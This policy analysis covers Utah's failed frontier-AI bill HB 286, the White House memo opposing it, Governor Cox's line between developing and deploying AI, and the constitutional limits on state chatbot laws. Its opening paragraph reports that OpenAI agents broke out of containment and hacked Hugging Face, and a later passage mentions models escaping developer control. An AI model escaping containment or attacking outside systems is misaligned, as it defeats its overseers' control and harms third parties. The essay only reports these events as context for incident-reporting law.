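The difference between what SB 53 and HB 286 count as a reportable incident mattered within months. OpenAI agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and California decided that the hack did not meet SB 53's threshold for a report, according to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. SB 53 counts a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. HB 286 would also have counted one that showed a materially increased catastrophic risk, even if nobody was hurt. It is debatable whether the Hugging Face hack met that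 test, since the risk had to be of mass casualties or a billion-dollar loss, but the lack of injuries alone would not have ruled out a report.

Illinois has since also passed a frontier AI law. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

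## How the White House pressed Utah

On 11 December 2025, Trump signed the executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), which set out a policy against state AI laws. Two months later, his staff wrote to Utah about HB 286.

### The December 2025 executive order

In the order, Trump describes AI as a race with adversaries that American companies can win only if they are "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation." He complains that fifty sets of rules make compliance difficult, particularly for start-ups. He also objects that some states push companies to build ideological bias into their models, and that some state laws reach beyond the state's borders. He wants to work with Congress to enact a "minimally burdensome national standard." Until that happens, he tells federal agencies to act against the "most onerous and excessive"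 state laws.

One of those means is litigation. The order gave the attorney general 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the order's policy. The task force can argue that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that it is unlawful for some other reason. The order also gave the Commerce Department 90 days, until 11 March 2026, to publish a review of existing state AI laws that identifies the onerous ones and any that the task force should challenge.

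The order mentions only one state's law, a Colorado measure on algorithmic discrimination. But two of its provisions bore directly on bills like HB 286, which consisted largely of duties to publish and report information. The Commerce Department had to identify laws that might compel AI companies to disclose or report information in violation of the First Amendment or another part of the Constitution. After that, the Federal Communications Commission was to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws.

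The order also threatened states' federal money. States with laws on the Commerce Department's list would lose their remaining "non-deployment funds" from the federal broadband program, which are for purposes other than building networks. Other agencies were to see whether they could attach conditions to their discretionary grants. Under those conditions, a state would have to refrain from enacting a conflicting AI law or, if it already had one, sign a binding agreement not to enforce it during the grant period.

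This last provision was the most relevant to a bill still under debate, because the Commerce Department's list covered only enacted laws, as Axios reported in *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026). The White House had not carried out any of its threats when Utah's legislators had to weigh them. In mid-June, there was still no sign that it had sued a state over an AI law or withheld money, according to Levy's *Just months after Trump warned states not to regulate AI* (2026).

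### What the child safety exception covers

Section 8 of the order tells two presidential advisers to draft a recommendation to Congress for a law that would preempt conflicting state AI laws. Under Section 8(b), the recommendation "shall not propose preempting otherwise lawful State AI laws" on child safety, computing and data center infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms), state governments' own purchase and use of AI, and further topics to be chosen later. This exception limits what the recommendation may propose. KUER and others described it more broadly, as a carve-out for child safety from federal preemption.

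The order's exception for child safety laws limits only what the administration will ask Congress to do. It does not stop the task force from suing over a child safety law, the Commerce Department from calling one onerous, or an agency from holding one against a state that applies for a grant. The words "otherwise lawful" narrow the exception further, since the attorney general could argue that a particular law is unconstitutional. Utah could not have sued to enforce the exception, because the order creates no rights against the federal government. Mintz described the order more carefully than most, writing that it "hinted at" an exemption.

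HB 286 combined a child protection plan with duties on catastrophic risk. Section 8(b) also does not specify whether such a mixed law would be exempt as a whole, in part or not at all.

David Sacks, the technology investor who was Trump's special adviser for AI and crypto, described the exception more generously at the signing ceremony, saying that some state rules would be exempt, including those on child safety, Deseret News (2025) reported. Model Republic's *Utah's AI bill is everything David Sacks asked for* quotes a blunter remark: "kid safety, we're going to protect. We're not pushing back on that." A state legislator could reasonably have taken this as a promise to leave such laws alone, although the order contains no such promise.

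### From reassurance to the memo

In Utah, the exceptions reassured Kirk Cullimore, the Senate majority leader. *What Utah leaders say about Trump’s preemption on AI state regulations* (Cabrera, 2025) quotes him as saying that Trump was "looking more at California, Colorado, New York," states that wanted to regulate the models themselves. He expected Utah could still regulate how AI products deal with consumers, though he thought no president should legislate by executive order. Fiefia called the order an overreach that ignored the Tenth Amendment. Shortly before the signing, Cox had posted that he would prefer an order "focused on human flourishing," under which states would help protect children while the country sped up its work on AI.

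By January, Utah's Senate leaders believed that the White House had backed away from challenging the state. A Deseret News (2026) headline suggested that Utah might have persuaded the administration to "back off on AI regulations." But HB 286 did not fit easily with Cullimore's stated reason for feeling safe. KSL's *Deadly AI relationships with children?* reported that he expected the Senate to support Fiefia's companion chatbot bill, HB 438, as consumer protection. He already had doubts about HB 286 before the White House wrote to him, because he worried that it would influence how companies create future models, which Utah had so far avoided.

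White House officials spoke with Fiefia several times in the first half of February and urged him not to move the bill forward, Axios reported. Its source said that the officials offered no changes that could make the bill acceptable, and that one told Fiefia nothing he could do would satisfy the official. The account rests on one unnamed person, but Fiefia has confirmed part of it. He said the memo was not a "huge shocker" because he had already been hearing the administration's concerns, according to NPR's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI*. The House circled HB 286 on 5 February, a week before the memo.

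The White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs handles the president's relations with state and local governments. Its *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026) is dated 12 February (Mintz gives 15 February, the day Axios broke the story). In the one sentence below the heading, the office says it is "categorically opposed" to HB 286 and calls it "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda." It gives no legal ground, identifies no objectionable provision and proposes no amendment. The page names no recipient, but Axios reported that it went to Cullimore, even though the bill was still in the House.

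The White House was more flexible with other states two months later. Axios reported in April that Republican bills in Tennessee and Nebraska had also started out resembling California's and New York's laws. Ken Yager, the Tennessee sponsor, told a committee that he had amended his bill at the White House's suggestion after a phone call that morning. He said it no longer regulated a company "simply because they are a frontier developer" and now covered "only chatbots." The Nebraska bill was narrowed in the same way. White House officials could have asked for the same cut in Utah, but it would have removed most of HB 286 and left something close to HB 438, which Fiefia was already sponsoring. That may be what they meant by "unfixable," though they never explained the word.

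### How a memo without legal force can stop a bill

Roll Call's *State politics color reception to Trump’s AI ‘framework’ order* (2026) describes the memo as an attempt at "informal influence." In Utah that influence worked mainly through the Republican Party. Few legislators gain from a public quarrel with a president of their own party, and Axios reported in March that fear of angering the White House was discouraging Republican AI bills in several states. A Deseret News opinion piece from the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank that supported HB 286, called loyalty "a very important political virtue" but argued that it "should go both ways."

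The memo's brevity probably helped the White House, because a sponsor cannot amend a bill to meet an unstated objection. ParentsRISE!, a parents' group, made this complaint in its letter to Cox about the bill, describing the officials as "unwilling to engage with this bill on its merits."

Some Republicans resisted. In early March, 50 Republican state lawmakers, two of them from Utah, protested to Trump about the pressure. Fiefia challenged a sitting Republican state senator, Dan McCay, in the June primary and won with 69.5 percent of the vote, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Defying the White House evidently did not ruin Fiefia, though legislators did not have this result to go by in February. Other issues were also in play, and one primary is not enough to judge how the rest of the legislature would have fared.

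Utah lawmakers also had to consider that passing HB 286 would carry a real risk of a court fight with the Justice Department. The task force could challenge the bill only after it became law, but the memo had already shown that the White House considered it contrary to its policy. Roll Call found that such threats worried Republican-led states more than Democratic-led ones. A business representative in Colorado had seen little attention paid to the order there. In Texas, David Dunmoyer of the conservative Texas Public Policy Foundation said lawmakers wanted to "pause and wait and see what happens."

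Dunmoyer also took the threat to grants seriously. Texas had approval for $1.27 billion in broadband funds, and he said choosing between this money and the state's AI law would be "tremendously hard." In Virginia, Democrats tabled or killed more than a dozen AI bills in 2026 partly because they feared losing broadband money, according to Pluribus News' *AI legislation falters as White House applies pressure*. The threat may have been weaker than it looked. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union told Roll Call that Congress had created the broadband program and the executive branch has limited power to change its conditions. Kevin Welch of EFF-Austin, a digital rights group, thought the administration was more likely to use such threats against Democratic states. There is little evidence that money was decisive in Utah, where two legislative leaders cited national security when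 they explained the White House's objection.

The bill was also short of time. Utah's session had about three weeks left when the memo arrived, and opponents can defeat a circled bill by keeping it circled until the session ends. Melissa McKay of the Child First Policy Center, a Utah advocacy group, told Axios that the "mid-session attack memo" had created "enough confusion and conflicting opinions to doom it." McKay regretted the bill's failure and was ready to blame the White House, but her explanation is plausible. House members had many other bills waiting and little reason to spend hours on one that the Senate majority leader already doubted and that the White House had now told him it opposed.

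### The administration's reasons and the replies

The memo gives no reasons, so the only sources for the administration's case are the order, officials' public remarks and what Utah legislators said they had heard.

**A patchwork of state laws.** An AI company usually offers the same model across the country, so the strictest state can set the rule for everyone. No state legislature has to answer for the combined cost of the laws. At the signing, Sacks said states had more than a thousand AI bills in progress and had passed over a hundred, with "50 states running in 50 different directions." Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told reporters that innovators need certainty about how they can develop their products and that only Congress can provide it. Linda Moore, president of the industry group TechNet, supported the order for similar reasons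 and said states would still have "a vital role."

Model Republic replies that HB 286 was designed to avoid a patchwork of state laws. The bill copied most of California's law, exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue, and allowed federal reporting rules to replace Utah's. Sacks had even praised New York Governor Kathy Hochul for bringing her state's law closer to California's.

The reply is convincing for independent start-ups, since the bill's main duties would not have applied to them. It also answers Trump's complaint at the signing that companies would have to go to 50 states for approval, because HB 286 gave Utah no power to approve or block a model. It only partly answers the concern about a patchwork of state laws. The bill would have required a child protection plan, which neither California nor New York did, and Utah's AI office could have declined to accept federal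 reports in place of its own. Consistency with California's law also would not reassure someone who thinks that law is a mistake.

The order's objection to ideological bias has no obvious connection to HB 286, which set no rules for what companies' models should output about anyone.

Trump said at the signing that only one country would benefit from AI and that China had an advantage because it was unified, with "one vote and that's President Xi." If the race is as close as he believes, even small delays could harm the country in ways that a state legislature has little reason to consider. *As White House blocks Utah AI bill* (Cabrera, 2026) reports that Republican leaders in Utah worried that rules on development would drive companies abroad in search of laxer laws. McCay, the senator whom Fiefia later defeated, objected that HB 286 covered whistleblowers and risk disclosures as well as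 children's safety. *Trump wants to stop states from regulating AI* (Riccardi, 2026) quotes McCay's prediction that the bill would have "driven Utah out of the AI innovation business."

Fiefia answered in committee that his bill would not touch development or "micromanage algorithms." It required companies to explain how they would keep people safe and to report incidents. The bill's text also weakens McCay's prediction, because the duties did not depend on where a company was based, so companies could not have escaped them by leaving Utah. The largest developers already had to prepare much of the same material for California, so HB 286 on its own would probably have slowed them very little. The argument about China is stronger against dozens of such laws than against this one.

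Michael Toscano, who directs the Family First Technology Initiative at the Institute for Family Studies, questioned whether Sacks was consistent. KUER quotes him saying that Sacks had pushed harder than anyone to loosen controls on exporting Nvidia's AI chips to China, which Toscano considered a far greater danger to national security than Fiefia's bill. "So they want it both ways," he said. This is fair criticism of Sacks's priorities, but it doesn't rebut the argument about regulation, since Sacks could be wrong about chips and still be right about state laws.

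Sen. Michael McKell, who was to sponsor HB 286 in the Senate, said on 17 February that the White House had raised national security concerns. He did not explain them when KUER asked. House Speaker Mike Schultz said he could understand the administration's concerns when states start "telling the federal government around what to do on national security," according to Cabrera.

Schultz's description does not match the bill, which put its duties on companies and excluded lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk. A better version of the argument, which no official is on record making, is that HB 286 dealt with biological weapons, cyberattacks and stolen model weights, on which federal agencies have expertise and secret intelligence that Utah lacks. The bill would also have collected sensitive reports about unreleased models in a small state office, an attractive target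 for foreign spies. Its redaction and confidentiality provisions would not have protected those files from a hacker. If this was the White House's worry, an amendment could have addressed it by sending the most sensitive reports to a federal agency instead.

### The dispute over the child safety promise

Critics accused the White House of breaking its word. The Institute for Family Studies piece argued that it had "abruptly reneged on its compromise with red state lawmakers," since the assurance about child safety had been meant for Trump voters who disliked the order. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said in the group's statement that the memo proved Sacks would "steamroll any law that gets in tech's way." An unnamed White House official told NPR that the administration had never told a state it could not enact child safety protections, but did not comment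 specifically on the memo.

The administration can defend itself by citing the order's text, because opposing a state bill is different from asking Congress to preempt a state law. The memo also did not oppose HB 438, and the bills in Tennessee and Nebraska kept their chatbot provisions. The administration seems to object to rules on frontier developers but tolerate some rules on chatbots.

Sacks's own words are harder to defend. He had said that the administration was not pushing back on children's safety, yet the memo opposed all of HB 286, including the child protection plan, and did not offer to keep that part. Events in Florida also weaken his claim. Governor Ron DeSantis's AI bill would have given parents control over their children's access to companion chatbots, and Pluribus News reported that it stalled after the administration opposed it, although the bill also covered other subjects.

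Fiefia was conciliatory at first. In February he told KUER he saw the memo as the start of "a future partnership and dialogue." By April, at a campaign meeting that Riccardi attended, he summed up the administration's position as "We want zero regulations on AI." The chatbot rules that survived in Tennessee and Nebraska suggest he was exaggerating.

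## The line Cox draws between building AI and selling it

The White House tolerated some chatbot rules while fighting rules on frontier developers, which came close to a distinction Cox had drawn since the previous summer. He wanted states to leave the development of AI models largely alone but regulate their deployment in products people use.

### How he drew the line in 2025

In June 2025, while Congress was considering a ban on state AI laws, Cox accepted much of the argument for it. He agreed on his monthly PBS broadcast that "a hodgepodge" of state laws would make the country "fall behind" and lose a global race, Deseret News reported. He hoped the final text would block "the bad kind of regulation" but spare Utah's kind, which he said did not tell companies how to develop their models. In their article that month, Cox and Busse wrote that Utah's AI office seeks policies on the technology's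 effects on people and avoids "mandates on how AI systems are created and developed." They also warned of overreach in a wave of AI proposals, some prompted by "existential concerns."

In November, Cox described AI as an international arms race, telling Inskeep in *Utah Gov. Spencer Cox says states should retain power to regulate AI* that if America did not expand its data centers, China and Russia would expand theirs. But he also described AI as a danger to families. He called for being "incredibly cautious" about deployment that affects children, families and schools, and said he was very worried about "any type of federal incursion" into states' power to regulate AI. His arms race remark was about data centers and electricity, and in his Washington interview in February he applied the same reasoning to the models themselves.

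Cox made the argument to technology executives at a state AI summit in Salt Lake City on 2 December. *‘States must act’* (Cabrera, 2025) quotes him as saying that once a company uses its tools to give his child a sexualized chatbot, "then it's my business and it's the government's business." It also reports him saying that government should not tell companies how to develop AI. Deseret News reports a milder position from the same speech, that he opposes *heavy-handed* regulation of development. The difference matters for HB 286 because the milder position leaves room for a light rule on developers, such as a duty to publish a safety plan.

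In a post nine days later, just before Trump signed the executive order, Cox again gave states the job of protecting children, Cabrera reported. He returned to the theme in a *National Review* article with Busse and Jefferson Moss, who runs Utah's economic development office. *News & Media*, from Utah's Pro-Human AI Initiative, dates the article to 18 December and summarizes it as a call for a national framework in which states help ensure that AI "deployment" strengthens families and workers. Utah Policy's *America needs AI that is pro-human* quotes the article's response to the charge that rules hold the industry back: "Guardrails do not slow innovation. Done right, they can accelerate it."

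Cox does want to influence how companies build AI. He told the summit that AI should remain understandable and avoid designs that mislead people. But he mostly relied on gentle means, such as research partnerships and an award for the best "pro-human" AI companies. *Six Pillars of Pro-Human AI*, from Utah's Pro-Human AI Initiative, similarly aims to "encourage" responsible development. So he seems to accept the state influencing AI development but object to it giving orders.

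### The argument behind it

Cox has never laid his reasoning out step by step, but his statements add up to something like this:

1. Developing AI models is a contest between nations, and conflicting state rules could make the United States lose it.
2. States should therefore not tell companies how to develop their models.
3. Protecting residents, especially children, from harmful products is a traditional job of the states.
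4. AI harms residents through the products that companies deploy.
5. States may therefore regulate deployment.

Cox's distinction between building AI and selling it is an argument about good policy. A state could have the legal power to regulate development and still be wise not to use it, and nothing in the national dispute over state AI laws shows that states lack that power.

The worry about conflicting rules extends beyond development more than Cox suggests. Fifty states could write fifty sets of chatbot rules, each with its own warnings and age checks, and a company would have to follow them all. Cullimore, the Senate majority leader, gave a partial answer when he told Cabrera that companies making therapy chatbots in Utah were more willing to develop them because they knew they were within state law. That is a good reason for a state to have clear rules, but it doesn't explain how a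 company would cope with fifty different sets of them.

Cox's own example fits the claim that harm comes through deployed products, but AI can also do harm before anyone sells it. A thief could steal a model's weights from the company that trained it, or a model could escape its developer's control during testing. To keep states out of development altogether, Cox would have to leave those dangers to the federal government.

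### The comparison with social media

Cox's main reason for acting early is what happened with social media. He told the December summit that social media companies had "knowingly" made products that left young people with eating disorders and anxiety and led directly to many suicides, Deseret News reported. "However much you hate social media, you do not hate it enough," he said. In June, Cox and Busse had partly blamed government, writing that the harm resulted from "delayed, fragmented policymaking." In the *National Review* article, Cox and his co-authors argued that AI could do more damage because it can imitate human relationships and tailor its manipulation to each person.

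The comparison is a fair warning against waiting for complete evidence, because millions of children may have grown up with a product by the time researchers agree on how much harm it does. The business models are also similar, since a company that profits from keeping teenagers on a feed or talking to a chatbot has reason to make the product hard to put down.

It does not show that chatbots are already causing harm on the same scale. Fiefia told the House that 72% of teenagers had tried companion chatbots and that more than half used them regularly, Cabrera reported, but those figures don't measure harm. Kevin Frazier of the Abundance Institute, a Utah think tank, told Deseret News that Fiefia's bills rested on blaming AI for much deeper mental health problems and on "a handful of unrepresentative users." He added that AI companies had already shown they could improve their products quickly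 in response to the market. Cox would presumably reply that people expected the same of social media companies.

The comparison also gives little support to two other parts of Cox's position. If "fragmented" policymaking was part of the problem, that is a reason to prefer one national law over many state ones. His complaint about social media is also largely about how companies designed their products. A social media company can remove infinite scrolling by changing its app, but a chatbot's tendency to flatter users or discuss suicide may come partly from how its model was trained, so a state that wants to fix the design may have to regulate development too.

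### Did HB 286 regulate development?

Cullimore told Deseret News in January that Utah had always wanted "a super light touch on the technology and the development of AI." He said HB 286 was not dead on arrival but needed work to make sure it didn't dictate how companies develop their models.

Fiefia denied that it did, telling the House committee that the bill contained "no content mandates" and "no government pre-approval," according to *Utah bill requires AI companies to share safety plans for children* (Cabrera, 2026). He said he had already removed provisions for a mandatory outside audit and state standards for safety protocols, either of which would have given Cullimore a much stronger case.

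Cullimore and Fiefia were partly addressing different questions. Cullimore worried about the bill's influence on future models, while Fiefia denied that it gave companies orders about them. A disclosure law can influence a company without giving such orders, and supporters of HB 286 hoped the bill would do so. Fiefia cited a company that, by his account, rushed out its chatbot two weeks early to beat a competitor and ignored its safety protocols. He wanted companies to behave differently before release, a stage that is at least close to development.

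Fiefia's summary of the request to companies, "just tell us how you're going to keep our kids safe," also understated what the bill required. A large developer had to publish its plans and follow them. The developer chose what the plans said, as Model Republic emphasized in defending the bill, but the Utah Legislature's text required them to describe how the developer "uses third parties" to assess its risks and how it incorporates national and international standards. It is unclear whether a developer that did neither could have complied by saying so.

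One way to sort the provisions is by whether their duties would apply to a company that had trained a frontier model but had no product on the market.

The child protection plan would not have applied to such a company. It covered only developers that operated a large chatbot likely to attract minors, and only how that chatbot behaved with them. The same is true of the child safety summaries and the reports on child safety incidents. These provisions regulate deployment, so Fiefia has the stronger argument here. Oddly, he told the committee that the child protection plan was the more restrictive part of the bill, because other states didn't require one.

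The catastrophic-risk plan, which the bill called a public safety plan, would have applied because the duty depended on computing power and revenue rather than on sales to anyone. The plan covered how a company judges and handles dangerous abilities. Cullimore is right that this would have influenced how companies make models, though "dictate" is too strong because each company would have set its own thresholds. The public summaries of catastrophic risk are harder to classify. They concerned the model as a whole, but they were due only before its release, and Fiefia's description of the bill as disclosure fits them well.

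The model-weight security part of the catastrophic-risk plan dealt specifically with unreleased models. No Utah resident could have bought one, so Cullimore is clearly right about the subject matter. His worry about stifling innovation is weaker here, because a company can guard a model better without building it differently. Keeping weights away from foreign thieves would even help the United States in the race that Cox cares about.

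**Reports on internal use** went furthest over Cox's line between building AI and selling it, because the bill's quarterly report covered models that the public might never see. Fiefia could truthfully say that this was only a report, but it would go to a state office and describe what happens inside a laboratory. Cox would have trouble defending that, since he wants states to stay out of development.

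The bans on misleading the public and on punishing whistleblowers do not fall clearly on either side of Cox's line. They resemble ordinary consumer protection and employment law, which states apply to companies of all kinds, and they would not have regulated how models are trained.

Andrew Wood of TechNet, the technology industry group, told the committee that the bill "improperly conflates" child safety with highly technical requirements for frontier models. He called the whole bill overly prescriptive, but his objection also suggests a compromise in which Utah would keep the child protection plan and drop the rest. That version would easily fit the line Cox draws. The full bill would fit only on the milder reading of his December speech, under which a light rule on development is acceptable. His June warning about overreach suggests that he might not have accepted such a rule. The bills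 he told the summit to expect in 2026 concerned AI companions, deepfakes, data ownership and health care.

### HB 438, the easier case

HB 438, Fiefia's companion chatbot bill, fits Cox's line much better. Cullimore sponsored it in the Senate, and his final rewrite, the fifth substitute of the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026), drew a similar line in its definitions. The duties applied to an "operator," a person or company that makes a companion chatbot available to users in Utah and has substantial control over its design, features or content moderation. Companies that only provided hosting, cloud computing or access to a model through an application programming interface (a connection that lets one company's software use another's) were not operators. A developer that sold access to its model while someone else ran the chatbot would have had no duties under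 the bill.

For all Utah users, operators had to prevent a companion chatbot from encouraging suicide, self-harm or harm to others, refer users who expressed such thoughts to crisis services, and label advertisements. For minors they also had to:

- remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human;
- provide no material that Utah law defines as harmful to minors, and take reasonable steps to stop the chatbot from encouraging sexual conduct, drug use, eating disorders or dangerous stunts;
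- turn targeted advertising off by default, and never sell the minor's personal data;
- give parents tools to limit or disable use, and to decide whether the child's data could train the chatbot.

The rules on harmful material and sexual conduct come very close to Cox's example of a sexualized chatbot. Only the parental control over training data regulates development, and it does so to a limited extent. The state's Division of Consumer Protection would have enforced the rules, with fines of up to $2,500 per violation.

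The bill still had gaps on its own subject. It would have exempted operators that used a state-approved age check from liability for violating its rules on minors. The drafters presumably meant to protect companies that teenagers had fooled, but the exemption's literal wording also covered an operator that knew a user was fifteen. The bill also defined companion chatbots narrowly, as products that presented themselves as primarily useful for companionship or an ongoing relationship. That definition would probably have excluded ChatGPT, the chatbot in the Adam Raine case. HB 286 had a wider definition that could have covered ChatGPT.

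Even this bill came close to regulating design. Earlier on 5 March, Sen. John D. Johnson had proposed the fourth substitute of the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026), which would have let a state office write standards for features that stop a chatbot from forming a relationship with its user. Operators that met the standards would have been safe from liability under the whole act. Cullimore's rewrite instead made those standards a subject for the AI office to study.

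### Rules that travel beyond Utah

A rule about products can also change how companies build models. Suppose an operator rents a model from a developer and has to stop its chatbot from encouraging suicide among users in Utah. It can filter the answers or change the chatbot's standing instructions. If those measures fail too often, the operator will ask the developer to retrain the model or will switch to another developer. The developer is unlikely to train and maintain a separate model for Utah, so people in Ohio would also get the retrained one. HB 438 put no duty on developers, but they would have faced pressure from customers who had to comply with it.

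Not every rule has this effect. A company could turn on break reminders, advertising labels and parental time limits only for Utah accounts, without changing the model. Rules about what a chatbot may say are more likely to spread, especially when the same company trains the model and runs the chatbot.

Few people would object to a rule from any state that made models less likely to encourage suicide. But other states could pass rules that Utah dislikes. Cullimore complained in December that California, Colorado and New York were imposing values that many Americans don't share on the baseline models. Cox had told the summit that "we have to apply Utah values to this new technology." If he is entitled to do that through rules on products, so are Democratic governors. The national race that Cox described in June depends on how much state laws slow or complicate the making of models, whatever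 those laws are nominally about. A state that regulated only deployment could still add to the hodgepodge.

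## Would the Supreme Court back Cox?

The Constitution does not draw Cox's distinction between building AI and selling it. To strike down a Utah AI law, a court would have to find that federal law displaced it, that it burdened interstate trade too heavily, or that it violated freedom of speech. The federal government could also try to avoid the courts by offering grants only to states without such laws. A law against the sexualized chatbots Cox predicts would be much easier to defend than HB 286.

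### Preemption

The December 2025 executive order could not have displaced either kind of law. President George W. Bush issued a memorandum directing state courts to comply with an international court's ruling on Mexican prisoners. Texas refused, and in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) the Supreme Court held that the president could not turn the ruling into binding domestic law on his own. Bush could at least cite a treaty and an international judgment, while Trump's order on AI rests on a policy that Congress has not enacted.

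The administration's best reply would rely on the president's power over foreign affairs. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Court struck down a California law that made insurers disclose policies they had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, because it interfered with agreements the president had made with Germany and other countries about Holocaust-era claims. HB 286 was also a disclosure bill, and Trump describes AI as a contest with China. But his order cites no foreign agreement that a Utah law would obstruct, and in *Medellín* the Court treated *Garamendi* as part of a narrow line of cases on settling international claims.

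An existing statute, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, is a more serious threat to state internet laws. It stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. In July 2026 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, ruled that Section 230 preempted a Texas requirement to monitor and filter content that minors could see, according to Mealey's *Split 5th Circuit Affirms 1 Injunction, Vacates Another In Social Media Law* (2026). A chatbot company would find this defense harder to use because its own model generates the replies. The company could argue that users' prompts shaped those replies, and the Supreme Court has not settled the question. HB 286's main duties concerned a company's own plans and conduct, so Section 230 would probably not have affected them.

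Congress could preempt both kinds of law. The rule in *Murphy v. NCAA*, that Congress may not give orders to state legislatures, would offer Utah little protection, even if a federal statute were worded like such an order and declared that no state may regulate AI. The 1978 airline law used similar wording, and the Court explained in *Murphy* that the law's real effect was to give airlines a federal right to operate under federal constraints alone. Congress could give AI developers the same kind of right. The case for preemption would be weaker if the statute banned state laws without giving companies any federal right or duty.

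A draft House bill from June 2026 would have barred state laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* (Law360). That wording would threaten HB 286's duties on catastrophic risk but probably not a ban on sexualized chatbots for minors. Congress had not acted by 24 September, when 26 attorneys general urged it to create a comprehensive framework, according to *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026).

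### Interstate commerce

Courts read the Commerce Clause as limiting what states can do to interstate trade, even when Congress has passed no law on the subject. They are most suspicious of laws that favor local businesses over out-of-state ones. Under the test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), they can also strike down an even-handed law if its burden on interstate trade clearly exceeds its local benefits.

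The leading recent case is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, wherever the farm was. Nearly all the pork came from other states, so farmers there had to change their barns or stop selling in California. The producers argued that a state may not control business practices beyond its borders. The Court rejected any general rule against state laws with large effects in other states and upheld the ban.

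That decision strongly favors Cox's example. A ban on offering sexualized chatbots to minors in Utah would treat a Salt Lake City company and a San Francisco company alike. If the San Francisco company chose to change its model nationwide, that would be like the farmers rebuilding their barns.

HB 286 was more vulnerable to a constitutional challenge than California's pork law because it had no geographic limit. California regulated pork sold in California, but Utah's bill, read literally, could have penalized a company for failing to publish a plan about a model that nobody in Utah used. Justice Neil Gorsuch's opinion in the pork case distinguished California's law from laws that directly regulate transactions wholly outside a state. A judge could have avoided the problem by reading HB 286 to cover only companies doing business in Utah, which would still have included most large developers.

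The *Pike* test would have been less of a danger, since large developers already had to do much of the same work for California. But four justices would have let the pork producers pursue their claim under that test, so Utah could not have counted on an easy win. An earlier Utah case, in which individual users challenged the state's social media law under the Commerce Clause, offers no help because the court dismissed that claim for lack of standing, according to *Zoulek v. Hass* (2024).

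### Sexual material and minors

The First Amendment is usually the hardest obstacle for a law about what companies may show people. If a law restricts protected speech because of its content, the state must satisfy strict scrutiny by proving that the law is the least restrictive way to achieve a compelling interest. States rarely succeed. A law that burdens protected speech only incidentally faces intermediate scrutiny and must advance an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. A law that restricts only unprotected speech needs just a rational basis.

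Restricting children's access to sexual material is a special case. In *Ginsberg v. New York* (1968), the Court upheld the conviction of a man who sold a pornographic magazine to a 16-year-old, even though adults could lawfully buy it. The Court restated the rule in *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025). A state may keep minors from a work that, taken as a whole, appeals to their prurient interest, shows specified sexual conduct in a way that is patently offensive for minors, and has no serious value for them. Such a restriction needs only a rational basis.

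In *Free Speech Coalition*, the justices voted 6–3 to uphold a Texas law requiring websites to check visitors' ages if more than a third of their material was sexual and harmful to minors. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for the majority that the power to keep children from such material includes the power to ask for proof of age. Because adults had to show proof too, he applied intermediate scrutiny and found that the law met it. Justice Elena Kagan wanted strict scrutiny because the law impeded adults' access to speech that is constitutionally protected for them (Howe, 2025, *Court allows Texas' law on age-verification for pornography sites*). Her objection would carry much less weight against a chatbot rule that did not affect adults.

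A ban on giving minors chatbots that produce material obscene for minors would fit these precedents well, so Cox's confidence is well founded for such a law. One rule in HB 438, the companion chatbot bill, used Utah's existing definition of material harmful to minors.

But "sexualized" can mean much more than that. In a footnote, Thomas wrote that the Texas law could not conceivably apply to a PG-13 or R-rated movie. A chatbot that flirts with a fifteen-year-old, or plays a jealous girlfriend without describing sex, might alarm any parent without being obscene by this standard. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. It refused to create a new category of speech that states could forbid only to children, and it did not make an exception for games because they are interactive. HB 438's rule against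 encouraging minors toward sexual conduct, drug use or eating disorders would have met the same objection.

Utah could reasonably argue that a companion chatbot is more like a predatory adult than a video game, because it can focus on one lonely child and adapt to what the child tells it. The First Amendment does not protect an adult's words when he solicits a minor for sex, because they are part of a crime. But a chatbot cannot commit a crime, and its operator may not have intended the conversation, so the justices would have to decide how far the comparison holds.

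Age checks raise a separate problem. Texas's law covers sites with a large share of sexual material, but most conversations with a general-purpose chatbot have nothing to do with sex. If Utah made every adult prove their age before asking a chatbot for a recipe, it would burden protected speech much more than Texas does. The Court left open whether Texas could require age checks for the other content on a covered site.

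### Whether chatbot output is speech

All of this assumes that a chatbot's replies count as speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned Florida and Texas laws on content moderation, the Court said that a social media company expresses itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts. A company that trains a chatbot to be cheerful, or to refuse certain topics, can argue that it makes similar choices. But the case did not involve chatbots, and Justice Amy Coney Barrett questioned in a concurrence whether a company is still expressing itself when it hands such decisions to an AI tool.

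In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, considered whether a chatbot's output is speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the mother of a 14-year-old who had died by suicide was suing the company behind Character.AI, the companion service her son had used. The company asked Conway to dismiss the case on free speech grounds. She wrote that she was "not prepared" at that stage to hold that the output was speech, though she let the company argue that its users had a right to receive it. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before an appeals court could review her decision.

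Cox's narrow example does not depend on whether chatbot output is speech. If it is not, the First Amendment barely restricts Utah here, and if it is, *Ginsberg* still lets the state keep material that is obscene for minors away from them. The question matters much more for rules about flirtation, emotional dependence or bad advice, where Utah might have no such exception.
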